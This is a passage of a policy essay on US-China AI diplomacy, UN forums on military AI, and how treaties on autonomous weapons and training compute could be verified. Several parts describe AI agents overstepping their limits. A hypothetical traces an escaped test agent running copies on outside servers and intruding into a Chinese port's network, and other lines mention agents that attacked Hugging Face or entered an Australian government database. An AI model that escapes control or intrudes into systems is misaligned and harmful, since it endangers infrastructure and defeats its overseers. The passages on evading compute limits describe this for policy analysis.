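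A rule that humans must be involved in every military decision would restrict many autonomous weapons, while a rule that they must be involved only in launching a major operation would permit nearly all of them. Suppose a general orders an attack on an island and sends 500 drones that select their own targets. The first rule would require a person to take part in each choice of target, but the general's order would be enough to satisfy the second.

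Bessent gave the interview on a Friday, while delegates in Geneva were negotiating over autonomous weapons. The United States opposed a binding protocol there. The two positions can be consistent, because a government may favour human involvement and still oppose a legal requirement for it. But other delegations had no text from Shenzhen to hold either country to.

More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. For now, it rests on an American account of a conversation. The Lima statement is narrower but has a firmer basis because both governments published it.

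### One incident through the channel

Neither government has defined an AI incident. Bessent has spoken only of serious incidents, and Berkowitz found it unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The term could cover an escaped agent, a stolen model, a pathogen designed with AI, or a military system that fires by mistake. Bessent also alleges that Chinese models have been used in cyberattacks, so one side might want to report a cyberattack as an AI incident when the other considers it ordinary crime.

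Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Saturday in Washington, an American developer discovers copies of a test agent running on rented servers outside the company. Based on the logs, the copies appear to have entered the network of a Chinese port, where it is mid-afternoon. No rules have been published, so the steps below are assumptions about how a working channel might operate.

1. **The company tells the US government.** The channel can be no faster than this step. California, for example, gives developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger, and an intrusion abroad might not meet the law's definition. The agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged one action every 25 seconds, so at their pace a delay of six hours would allow nearly 900 more.
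2. **An American official decides whether to send a warning.** Someone with the authority to do so has to be awake. The Treasury has led the talks with China, but it is not an obvious place to staff a night desk for computer emergencies.
3. **The official sends what the company knows.** A useful message would include the time of the escape, the addresses of the servers, the agent's task and ways to recognise its traffic. It would also state that no American agency ordered the intrusion, and name someone to call. The official might leave out the software flaw that the agent exploited, because Chinese hackers could use it elsewhere, although the port's engineers would need that information most.
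4. **China responds.** Its engineers could block the addresses and disconnect the port's cranes. Its government could ask the United States to shut down the servers and preserve the logs, and could tell its armed forces that the intrusion was probably an accident. It could also ignore the message, or copy the agent to study it.

Without the message, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers into a port that their navy might use in a war. A text from Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that rivals who distrust each other could easily misread such an incident as deliberate escalation.

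A prompt warning is more convincing than an apology after discovery, because a spy would rarely reveal an operation that the target had not noticed. Suppose Chinese officials initially think an accident and an operation are equally likely. They expect the United States to report 80 percent of accidents within three hours, and to send a false report in that time as cover for 5 percent of operations. A report within three hours would lower their estimate of the probability of an operation from 50 percent to about 6 percent.

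But silence would raise it to about 83 percent. When a channel is known to work, a missing message looks worse, so a government that hears late from its own companies could be in more danger than it was without the channel. Whatever the two governments agree on, they would therefore need domestic rules that require developers to report within hours.

#### Earlier channels as models

Older agreements offer ways to fill some of these gaps. During the Obama administration, the United States and Russia decided to use their nuclear risk reduction centres for urgent questions about cyber incidents. The centres date from 1987, and staff were on duty around the clock at the State Department and the Russian defence ministry, according to the joint statement published by The American Presidency Project.

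The United States and China created a hotline for cyber incidents in 2015. According to the White House text quoted in emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red Cyberphone* (2015), officials would review how quickly and well each side had answered requests for information and help with malicious cyber activity. They would use the hotline if a request led to a dispute. They would first meet by the end of 2015, then twice a year. The 2026 passages contain no such review and no schedule beyond November.

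### Objections to the missing definitions

The most immediate weakness is the lack of definitions. If two governments have not agreed on what counts as an incident, neither can say when the other has failed to report one. Defenders can reply that the 1963 hotline also came without a list of when to use it, and that the promise to report nuclear accidents followed eight years later. A loose term also lets an official call the other government about an event nobody foresaw.

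The reply works better for leaders than for duty officers. Kennedy or Khrushchev could decide whether a crisis was serious enough to contact the other side. A junior official who is about to tell a rival that an American company has lost control of an agent would want a rule to cite, and might delay without one. The two sides could start with a short list, such as any agent that enters the other country's systems without authorisation, and add to it after each case.

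Undefined "guardrails" are harder to defend than vaguely defined communication channels, which can still carry useful messages, because developers and armies cannot tell from a vague limit what to stop doing.

### Objections about the states left out

An agreement between two countries does not protect a third. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database, a channel between Washington and Beijing would have given Australia no warning. Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, took no part in the Lima statement, nor did any other nuclear-armed state except the United States and China. India and Pakistan have less time to assess a warning than those two countries do, because their missiles have much less distance to fly.

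Agreements between a few states sometimes gain more members. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States negotiated a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, and more than a hundred countries have joined it. If the United States and China agreed on a definition of an incident, other governments could adopt it without reopening the negotiation, though they would have had no say in it.

Washington has shown little interest in that second stage. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance reports that Trump also spoke hopefully of a three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin. That meeting could bring Russia into the talks on nuclear command, but there is no sign yet that AI would be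 on the agenda.

### Objections about chips and rivalry

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also covered overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes the meeting left unresolved. To Beijing, the United States may appear to want China to accept limits while also trying to hold it back.

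Bessent denies that the two policies conflict. He told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, but that requiring a human in major military operations has nothing to do with competition. History supports part of this. In May 1972 Richard Nixon went to Moscow and signed the first agreements limiting strategic nuclear weapons, two weeks after ordering the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Rivals also have more need than allies for a direct line of communication in a crisis.

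The argument is less persuasive for limits on AI itself. A country that is behind can agree to report accidents without giving up much, but a promise to slow down would help the leader keep its advantage. Chip controls therefore harm the prospects of an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose more than they harm the incident channel.

The choice of negotiators adds to the difficulty. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the trade teams now coordinate the AI talks and will probably concentrate on export controls and model governance. It helps that these teams already meet often and know each other. But an official bargaining over chips and tariffs may be tempted to trade a safety measure for a better deal on either, or to suspend the AI talks when the trade talks go badly.

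### Objections about durability

Direct agreements also depend heavily on the people who make them. The Geneva channel lapsed after one change of administration, and a different arrangement replaced the 2015 cyber dialogue after another. Even a permanent line is of little use if one side refuses to answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory.

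The September agreements at least give officials some routine work. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". That would require named offices, regular meetings and a written procedure, and the two governments have announced none of these for AI. Trump and Xi could put the Shenzhen understanding in writing at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

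## Who should write the rules, and in which forum

A deal between the United States and China gives the UN's other 191 members no say in its terms, and many of them want a say. At the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The speakers did not agree on which body, if any, should have authority over AI.

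### The American objection to global governance

The United States objects more to where UN talks might lead than to anything they have produced. When it voted against the 2025 resolution on military AI, it said the text "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a global governance regime, Klare reports. Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2026 that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also said that America wanted its allies and partners "to share in the benefits of this technology", Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*.

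Washington objects that central control would slow innovation and help authoritarian governments. The 2025 resolution arranged only three days of informal talks, which are unlikely to slow innovation. But the sponsors have asked for a little more each year and now want a structured dialogue, so the fear that talks will lead to central control has some basis. The objection about authoritarian governments is harder to dismiss. States that use AI to watch their own citizens have the same vote in the General Assembly as other states, and they could use a UN definition of "harmful" AI to justify censorship. But a government that stays out of the talks leaves those states to shape the definition.

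The United States works with other countries on AI through direct deals and coalitions whose members it chooses, but rejects bodies in which it could be outvoted. In June 2026 it hosted a summit of Pax Silica, a group of partner countries it convenes on AI supply chains. There Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". He offered them "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to new breakthroughs through partnerships among free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

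### China's UN-centred plan

China does not oppose international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes China's most recent policy statement, the Xiong'an Vision of October 2026, as calling for UN-centred regulation and more open-source cooperation, so that developing countries can use the most advanced AI and help set the rules. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models, so wider use of open models would also spread Chinese technology.

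China has also proposed a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, to coordinate policy and help countries, particularly in the Global South, build their own expertise. Premier Li Qiang announced the idea in Shanghai in July 2025, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Mills still described the organisation as a proposal in December 2026.

The proposed organisation is in tension with China's wish for the UN to have the central role. China offered Shanghai as the headquarters, and a host that pays for the building and much of the training usually has some influence over the agenda. The organisation could support the UN's work if it only ran courses, but if it also set technical standards, countries that relied on its help might adopt them before the UN had discussed any.

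China's support for the UN also weakens when the subject is weapons. In the full Assembly's 2025 vote on autonomous weapons, it abstained.

### Russia on sovereignty and access

Russia wants each state to choose its own controls on AI and all states to have the technology. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, Dmitry Chumakov, spoke in November 2026 for countries that want to build their digital future without "diktat" from certain states and corporations. Arevik Martirosyan, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, makes the case more fully. She argues, as many people who distrust Moscow would, that a few multinational companies hold most of the resources and infrastructure behind AI, so their decisions in effect define the rules for everyone else.

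In a paper, the Russian Federation (2026) attached "great importance" to discussing military AI. In its 2025 statement to the First Committee, it called for a comprehensive legal framework for information technology and raised the possibility of binding agreements. Yet it sees no convincing grounds for new restrictions on AI-based weapons. The two positions are compatible if Russia judges each treaty by whether it would limit Russia's own forces, as most large military powers do.

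### Developing states on voice and capacity

Mills notes that most of the states left out of the main AI initiatives as of 2024 are in the Global South. In November 2026, Cuba's delegate told the Second Committee that developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating and using AI and in setting the rules for it, according to EconoTimes.

Membership in a forum has limited benefit for a government that cannot afford to take part. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue.

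Developing states that are more likely to face autonomous weapons than to sell them have also proposed rules. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists 21 original sponsors of that year's resolution on these weapons, including Brazil, Kiribati, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Sri Lanka. None of the sponsors has nuclear weapons. When the First Committee approved the first such resolution in 2023, Egypt's delegate said that an algorithm "must not be in full control" of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

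### Europe's safeguards

European governments mostly want safeguards set through existing UN bodies. António Costa, the president of the European Council, told the Assembly in September 2026 that the UN should have a "central role" in global AI standards. He named two existing channels, the Global Dialogue and the Global Digital Compact (a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation) (The Brussels Times, *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts*, 2026).

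The same week, a group of countries led by Finland and Norway went further, declaring that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. They wanted compulsory testing of the most advanced models before release and suggested a new oversight body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Mills counts 22 signatories, while The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) reports 21. The United States, China and Britain did not sign, and Mills doubts that such a body would have much effect without them. The IAEA, by contrast, had both the United States and the Soviet Union as members when it opened in 1957.

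Britain prefers the G20, whose presidency it takes over in 2027. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that he would use the presidency to seek a single set of global standards. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, so a standard agreed there would cover nearly every company that trains the most capable models. But the G20 works by consensus and leaves out most of the world's governments.

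### The Russian draft in the Second Committee

On 25 November 2026, the Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian-drafted resolution on non-military AI in development. The resolution, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea, involved many of these disagreements.

According to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026), the draft was meant to review the first yearly cycle of the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue and to confirm governments' support for them. It affirms the UN's central role in coordinating the global discussion of AI. It also calls for technology transfer, stronger digital sovereignty, the protection of cultural and linguistic diversity, and a narrower gap between rich and poor countries. Under one of its 13 points, states must respect human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Judging by its text, the draft contains little that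 European governments had not already supported.

Their objections were mainly about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions began. That process is probably the review of the Global Digital Compact due in 2027. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural, and Britain said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus. States do not negotiate texts at the Global Dialogue, but a yearly resolution judging its work could bring negotiation back.

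The United States objected to the draft's content, saying it favoured particular technologies and approaches. The United States probably meant open-source software, because RAPSI reports that other delegations had accused Russia of giving it too much attention. Chumakov said that Russia had removed the most contentious passages and had not wanted to split the consensus on AI. He accused Western states of using procedural tricks to delay important decisions. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) presented the vote as a victory over those states.

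The vote was 79 in favour and 57 against, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN press release cited by EconoTimes, though Russian reports give 42 abstentions. The opponents had different aims. The United States does not want the UN to govern AI, while the EU wants to protect the UN's existing process.

The 79 states that voted for the Russian draft on AI did not speak for the developing world as a whole. On the same day, the committee approved a text on trade and development by 134 votes to 3, so at least 55 delegations supported that text but not the one on AI. Mexico voted for the Russian draft but asked states to respect the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue, which was close to the European complaint.

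The draft goes to the full Assembly in December. Since it is about development, it should need only a simple majority, which it would get if the vote matched the committee's. But the committee's 79 votes out of 136, or 58 percent, would fall well short of the two-thirds required for a recommendation on peace and security. By leaving out military AI, Russia avoided that requirement as well as a difficult subject.

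### The votes from 2023 to 2026

The table lists votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order, or only the votes in favour. For 2026, it lists only committee results.

| Subject | Year | Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| | 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| | 2025 | 156 in favour | 164–6–7 |
| | 2026 | 163 in favour | |
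| Military AI | 2024 | 165–2–6 | 159–2–5 |
| | 2025 | 166–5–5 | 167–5–5 |
| | 2026 | 171 in favour | |
| Nuclear command | 2025 | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 |
| Non-military AI (Second Committee) | 2026 | 79–57–47 | |

The committee and Assembly columns differ partly because some delegations miss one of the votes. Podar (2024), in *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, attributes that year's rise from 161 yes votes in committee to 166 in the full Assembly to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. In 2023 the full Assembly voted three days before Christmas, and ten fewer delegations took part than in the committee. Comparing one year's committee result with the next year's Assembly result can therefore suggest that opinion changed when it did not.

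#### Which states changed their votes

The United States made the most important change in position. It voted for the resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 but against the one in 2025. It also sponsored the first resolution on military AI but opposed the second.

The change of administration explains both of the United States' changed votes better than the wording of the texts does. The wording may still have played a part, because in 2025 the Assembly asked the Weapons Convention's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to the United Nations, and the United States does not want a treaty. But it also changed its vote on military AI, where the Assembly asked only for three days of talks. The new administration's suspicion extends beyond AI. On the day of the Russian draft, the United States opposed the trade text, saying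 that the subject belonged in bodies such as the World Trade Organization. It also opposed a text on sand and dust storms that mentioned meetings in Tehran.

Few states followed the country that withdrew its support. Between 2024 and 2025, votes in the full Assembly for the resolution on autonomous weapons fell by only two, and votes for the one on military AI rose by eight. A resolution can easily keep its majority after losing one vote, even that of a country that makes much of the technology.

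Other governments also changed position. Israel abstained on autonomous weapons in 2023 and voted no in 2025. India voted against the first resolution but neither opposed nor abstained two years later. Argentina helped propose a draft protocol on autonomous weapons in 2023 but, after a change of government, abstained in 2025. Poland and Türkiye, both NATO members, also abstained that year, so US allies as well as rivals have doubts.

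The nuclear resolution divided states far more. In the full Assembly, 44 states abstained on it, compared with seven on autonomous weapons and five on military AI.

### What each kind of forum can do

| Forum | Who can block a decision | Whom it binds | Who stays away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus body, such as the Weapons Convention | Any party | States that join the resulting protocol | About a third of UN members have not joined, but the main military powers have |
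| General Assembly | No single state | Nobody; its resolutions are recommendations | All can vote, but opponents can skip the meetings it sets up |
| Security Council | Any permanent member | Every UN member, if the Council so decides | 178 states have no seat |
| Invited coalition, such as REAIM | The host controls the invitations, and any guest can refuse to sign | Nobody in law | States without an invitation, and those that dislike the text |
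| Treaty made outside the UN | Nobody, if the negotiators allow votes | States that join | Usually the largest military powers |

The right to block decisions also persuades powerful states to attend. The United States took part in the Weapons Convention's Review Conference, where the consensus rule let it block decisions, but skipped the June talks on military AI, which it had been unable to prevent. No voting rule ensures both attendance and a strict text. To get both, a chair needs reluctant governments to want something from the deal.

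The Security Council faces the same difficulty more acutely. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* records that Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and peace on 31 December 2025. Four members can express a shared view, but a binding decision would need nine votes and no veto.

#### The landmine precedent

Campaigners who want to move negotiations out of the Weapons Convention usually cite landmines as a precedent. In 1996 the convention's parties agreed by consensus on weak limits on mines. That October Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the convention, and they signed one 14 months later. China, Russia and the United States never joined, although the United States cut back its use and export of mines for many years.

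The precedent now looks less secure. By December 2025 several countries, most of them Russia's neighbours, had announced that they would leave the treaty. They had given up a weapon that Russia kept, and they wanted it back after Russia invaded Ukraine. A ban on autonomous weapons that Russia did not join would again leave these countries without a weapon that Russia could use.

A treaty outside the UN would still have advantages. Its members could vote on the text, so a dispute over one word need not last for years, and they could ban weapons that target people even if Russia refused. It would probably work best among states that buy weapons from one another, because manufacturers that broke the rules could lose customers.

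#### Using more than one forum

Governments can use different forums for different tasks. The Center on International Cooperation describes coalitions, the deal between the United States and China, and the UN's universal bodies as three scales of work that might eventually converge. A direct channel suits accident reports, which need speed and a few people who know whom to call. A coalition suits the development of methods for testing military software, which requires engineers from armed forces that trust one another. A prohibition benefits more from wide membership, since each additional member makes the prohibited weapon harder to sell and to justify in public.

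The order of these steps affects who has a say. If twenty rich countries write a testing standard and the Assembly endorses it five years later, 170 governments will be asked to approve something they cannot change. The coalition could avoid this by inviting a few states that have little technology to join at the start and paying their costs. This would answer Zambia's complaint for a small fraction of the cost of the tests.

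### Evidence that would favour one forum

A comparison of forums should rest on how much each text changes behaviour, and how much of the world's dangerous activity takes place in the countries where behaviour changes. The number of signatures is a poor measure because, as the AI summits suggest, the weakest text may attract the most.

The choice between a strict treaty and a broad code depends heavily on whether countries outside the treaty respond to it. An example illustrates this, using invented figures because nobody has real ones. Suppose that each country's accidents with autonomous weapons are proportional to the number it owns. A strict treaty attracts 120 states that together own 10 percent of the weapons, and it prevents 80 percent of their accidents, which lowers the world total by 8 percent. A loose code attracts the countries that own the other 90 percent and prevents a tenth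 of their accidents, which lowers the total by 9 percent. But if shame also leads the countries outside the treaty to prevent 5 percent of their accidents, the treaty's effect rises to 12.5 percent.

Researchers would also have to separate the effect of a text from the effect of the kind of government that accepts it. An army that endorses a REAIM text and tests its software carefully may already have been careful. A better study would follow the same armies for several years before and after they endorse a text, and compare them with similar armies that did not. The test should be whether an army gives up something it wanted, for example by rejecting a system it had planned to buy or accepting a slower one.

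The next two years could supply some of this evidence. The case for consensus would be much stronger if, in 2028, the expert group recommended a binding protocol that required a major military power to give up a weapon it already had. It would be a good sign for the Assembly if states that voted no began to attend the structured dialogue and describe their own practice there. Coalitions would have evidence that they work if an army outside REAIM copied its members' tests because the tests were effective. If states do make a treaty outside the Convention, the first thing to watch would be whether arms makers in countries that refuse to join redesign their drones to keep selling to countries that have joined.

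## Whether commitments could be checked and would be kept

A buyer can see that an arms maker has redesigned a drone, but not how the drone will behave after its next software update. This makes it hard for one party to verify that another is keeping an agreement. States sometimes keep promises that nobody can check and break others despite inspections, so compliance also depends heavily on what each side gains from the agreement.

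### Why military AI is hard to inspect

Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Another expert could repeat the measurement and get the same answer. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, find no comparable method for detecting an AI system's harmful behaviour before it happens.

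An engineer can copy a model in minutes and install a different version once the inspectors have left, so an inspection reveals little about which version is used later. The same drone can also run with or without supervision. The loitering drone described earlier might attack a launcher that its operator picked from the video, or one it picked itself. The difference could be a single setting, and a film of the strike would look the same either way.

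A thorough inspection would also expose secrets. Inspectors would want the drone's recognition software, training data and records of past attacks, all of which would help an enemy disguise its launchers. Nuclear experts tried to solve a similar problem by using "information barriers", instruments that measure a warhead but display only a pass or a fail. Nobody has agreed on what such an instrument should measure for AI. Fujimoto and Benz judge that methods for studying what goes on inside neural networks do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

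Inspectors could instead run the system many times and watch what it does. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, who had five language models play national leaders in simulated crises. Violent or nuclear escalation was rare but occurred with most of the models. If a model escalates in one run out of 500, an inspector who runs it 100 times has about an 82 percent chance of seeing no escalation.

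Checking records after the event may be more practical. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who favour a ban on autonomous weapons, proposed that armies keep a sealed record of every attack. An army would give other states only a short code computed from the record. If a dispute arose, it would hand over the record, and anyone could recompute the code to check whether the record had been altered. This would keep the record secret until then, but a record falsified at the time of the attack would still match its code.

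### A pledge that leaves almost no trace

A promise to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, like the one Biden and Xi made in Lima, is very hard to verify. The forbidden software would need only a few computers, in some of a state's most secret buildings. Even an inspector allowed inside could not tell from watching officers at their screens whether the advice they were reading came from a model or an analyst.

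Such a system can stay hidden for years. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, which could send out launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. It reportedly left the last step to a small crew in a bunker. The Western public learned of Perimeter only in the early 1990s.

Inspectors could in principle check some physical parts of a nuclear launch system. If a launch requires two officers to turn keys, inspectors could look for wiring that bypasses the keys. That would confirm that people take the last step, but not where their advice came from. Otherwise a rival has to rely on spies, defectors and what a state publishes about itself. In December 2024, for example, the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires human action. The policy has some value as evidence because an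 official who ignored it would risk exposure by colleagues.

Leaders also have little obvious reason to give up this decision, so the temptation to cheat may be small. The temptation is stronger for early warning and launch advice, where software could save minutes.

### The arithmetic of a training limit

A limit on the computing used to train a model is easier to check, because large-scale training needs thousands of expensive chips and a great deal of electricity. An inspector can estimate how long a forbidden training run would take:

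time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × effective operations per second)

"Effective" accounts for the time that chips spend waiting for data. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second with the 16-bit numbers common in training, but in practice it might perform 4 × 10¹⁴.

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more. A site with 100,000 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so it would reach the limit in about 29 days. With 1,000 chips, the same run would take almost eight years, and the chips would be obsolete before it finished. Scher and colleagues, in their superintelligence proposal, set the ban at 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring from 10²².

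| Chips | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁴ operations | 10²² operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 16 | 495 years | 5 years | 18 days |

The table shows that a lower threshold makes violations harder to detect. A site with 100,000 H100s draws roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling, so it needs its own substation and is visible to satellites. A thousand H100s draw about as much as a hospital. Because the drafters would lower the ban's threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP, a violator could complete a banned training run in a month with a hundredth of the chips. Spotting large buildings would not be enough to catch this, so the drafters would also require monitoring of any group of more than 16 chips.

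How long 16 chips would need also depends on how their computing power is counted. The earlier estimate of two years, rather than five, assumed that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which double an H100's peak speed, and that they reach 50 percent of that peak instead of 40. A treaty would have to specify both assumptions.

The scheme depends on knowing where the chips are. New chips are fairly easy to track because very few factories can make them. Scher and colleagues would track those already sold by combining purchase records, compulsory reporting, data on power use, intelligence, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Even a good search could miss too many. If the world had ten million chips and inspectors found 99.9 percent of them, the missing 10,000 could perform 10²⁴ operations in three days and 10²⁶ in under ten months.

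### What weakens a training limit

Better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computing, according to the research group Epoch AI. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁴ in a little over four years. A developer could then train it without exceeding the strictest limit in Scher and colleagues' proposal.

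Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases far fewer, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). These included models that advanced the state of the art. California's law on advanced AI uses 10²⁶ operations as its threshold, and an international limit at the same level could miss some of the models it was meant to cover.

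Spreading training across many sites is another way to evade the limit. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion parameters on machines on three continents, using about 6 × 10²² operations. That is far less than the most capable models use, but already above Scher and colleagues' monitoring threshold. Sixty-three sites with 16 chips each would have about 1,000 chips in total without any single site exceeding the limit. Even if slow connections wasted half the chips' time, they would reach 10²⁴ operations in two months. The treaty would have to count linked sites as one, and inspectors would have to find the links.

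Developers also improve models after pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The speedup roughly coincided with the spread of reinforcement learning and of models that reason at length before answering. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* compares this extra reasoning to slow, methodical thought, and training to improving quick intuition.

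A treaty could count reinforcement learning towards the total. But much of that stage consists of the model producing answers, so it may look like ordinary use to someone monitoring the chips. Scher and colleagues would allow ordinary use, which includes longer reasoning.

### Tools for checking chips

Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant devices that would report what kind of work a chip is doing, but these still need to be developed.

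A chip's location is probably the easiest thing to check. A server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. The check fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another machine.

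Finding out what a chip has computed is harder. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later hand over a record of the whole run, and a verifier would repeat a few randomly chosen parts to check that the fingerprints match. This would take much less computation than repeating the whole run. But the verifier needs access to the developer's data and methods, or a computer that both sides trust to do the comparison without revealing them. The verifier also can't use the fingerprints to check chips that nobody has declared.

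States may not want such devices. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chip contained a back door for tracking or remote control, which the company denied. A monitor that satisfies the United States could look to China like a tool for sabotage, so each side would want to examine how it was designed and made. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that arms control is not ready for military AI, and want AI researchers to lead the development of the tools.

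### The exchange over perplexity

Because the amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do, OpenAI suggested measuring the model instead. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in the post *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a text piece by piece and gives each possible next piece a probability. Suppose it gives the four pieces that actually occur in a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely pieces. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers usually report its logarithm,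 which they call loss.

Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. They said that after an agent escaped, OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". If so, a company can restrain itself without being legally required to, but it has reason to want its rivals to do the same.

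Limits on pretraining loss might not last long. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for the evaluator METR and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the old rate, a limit set 0.1 below the current model's loss would have lasted four and a half years, but at the new rate it would last less than eight months. The test used a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), though Mowshowitz doubts that it was.

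Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, above all that it does not account for reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would therefore push companies towards reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

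In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure this effect with models that anyone can download. Models with the same perplexity kept improving over time, at about 52 percent of the pace of the best open models. If that held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, which would still be a large effect for a single rule. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining might put far more effort into everything else.

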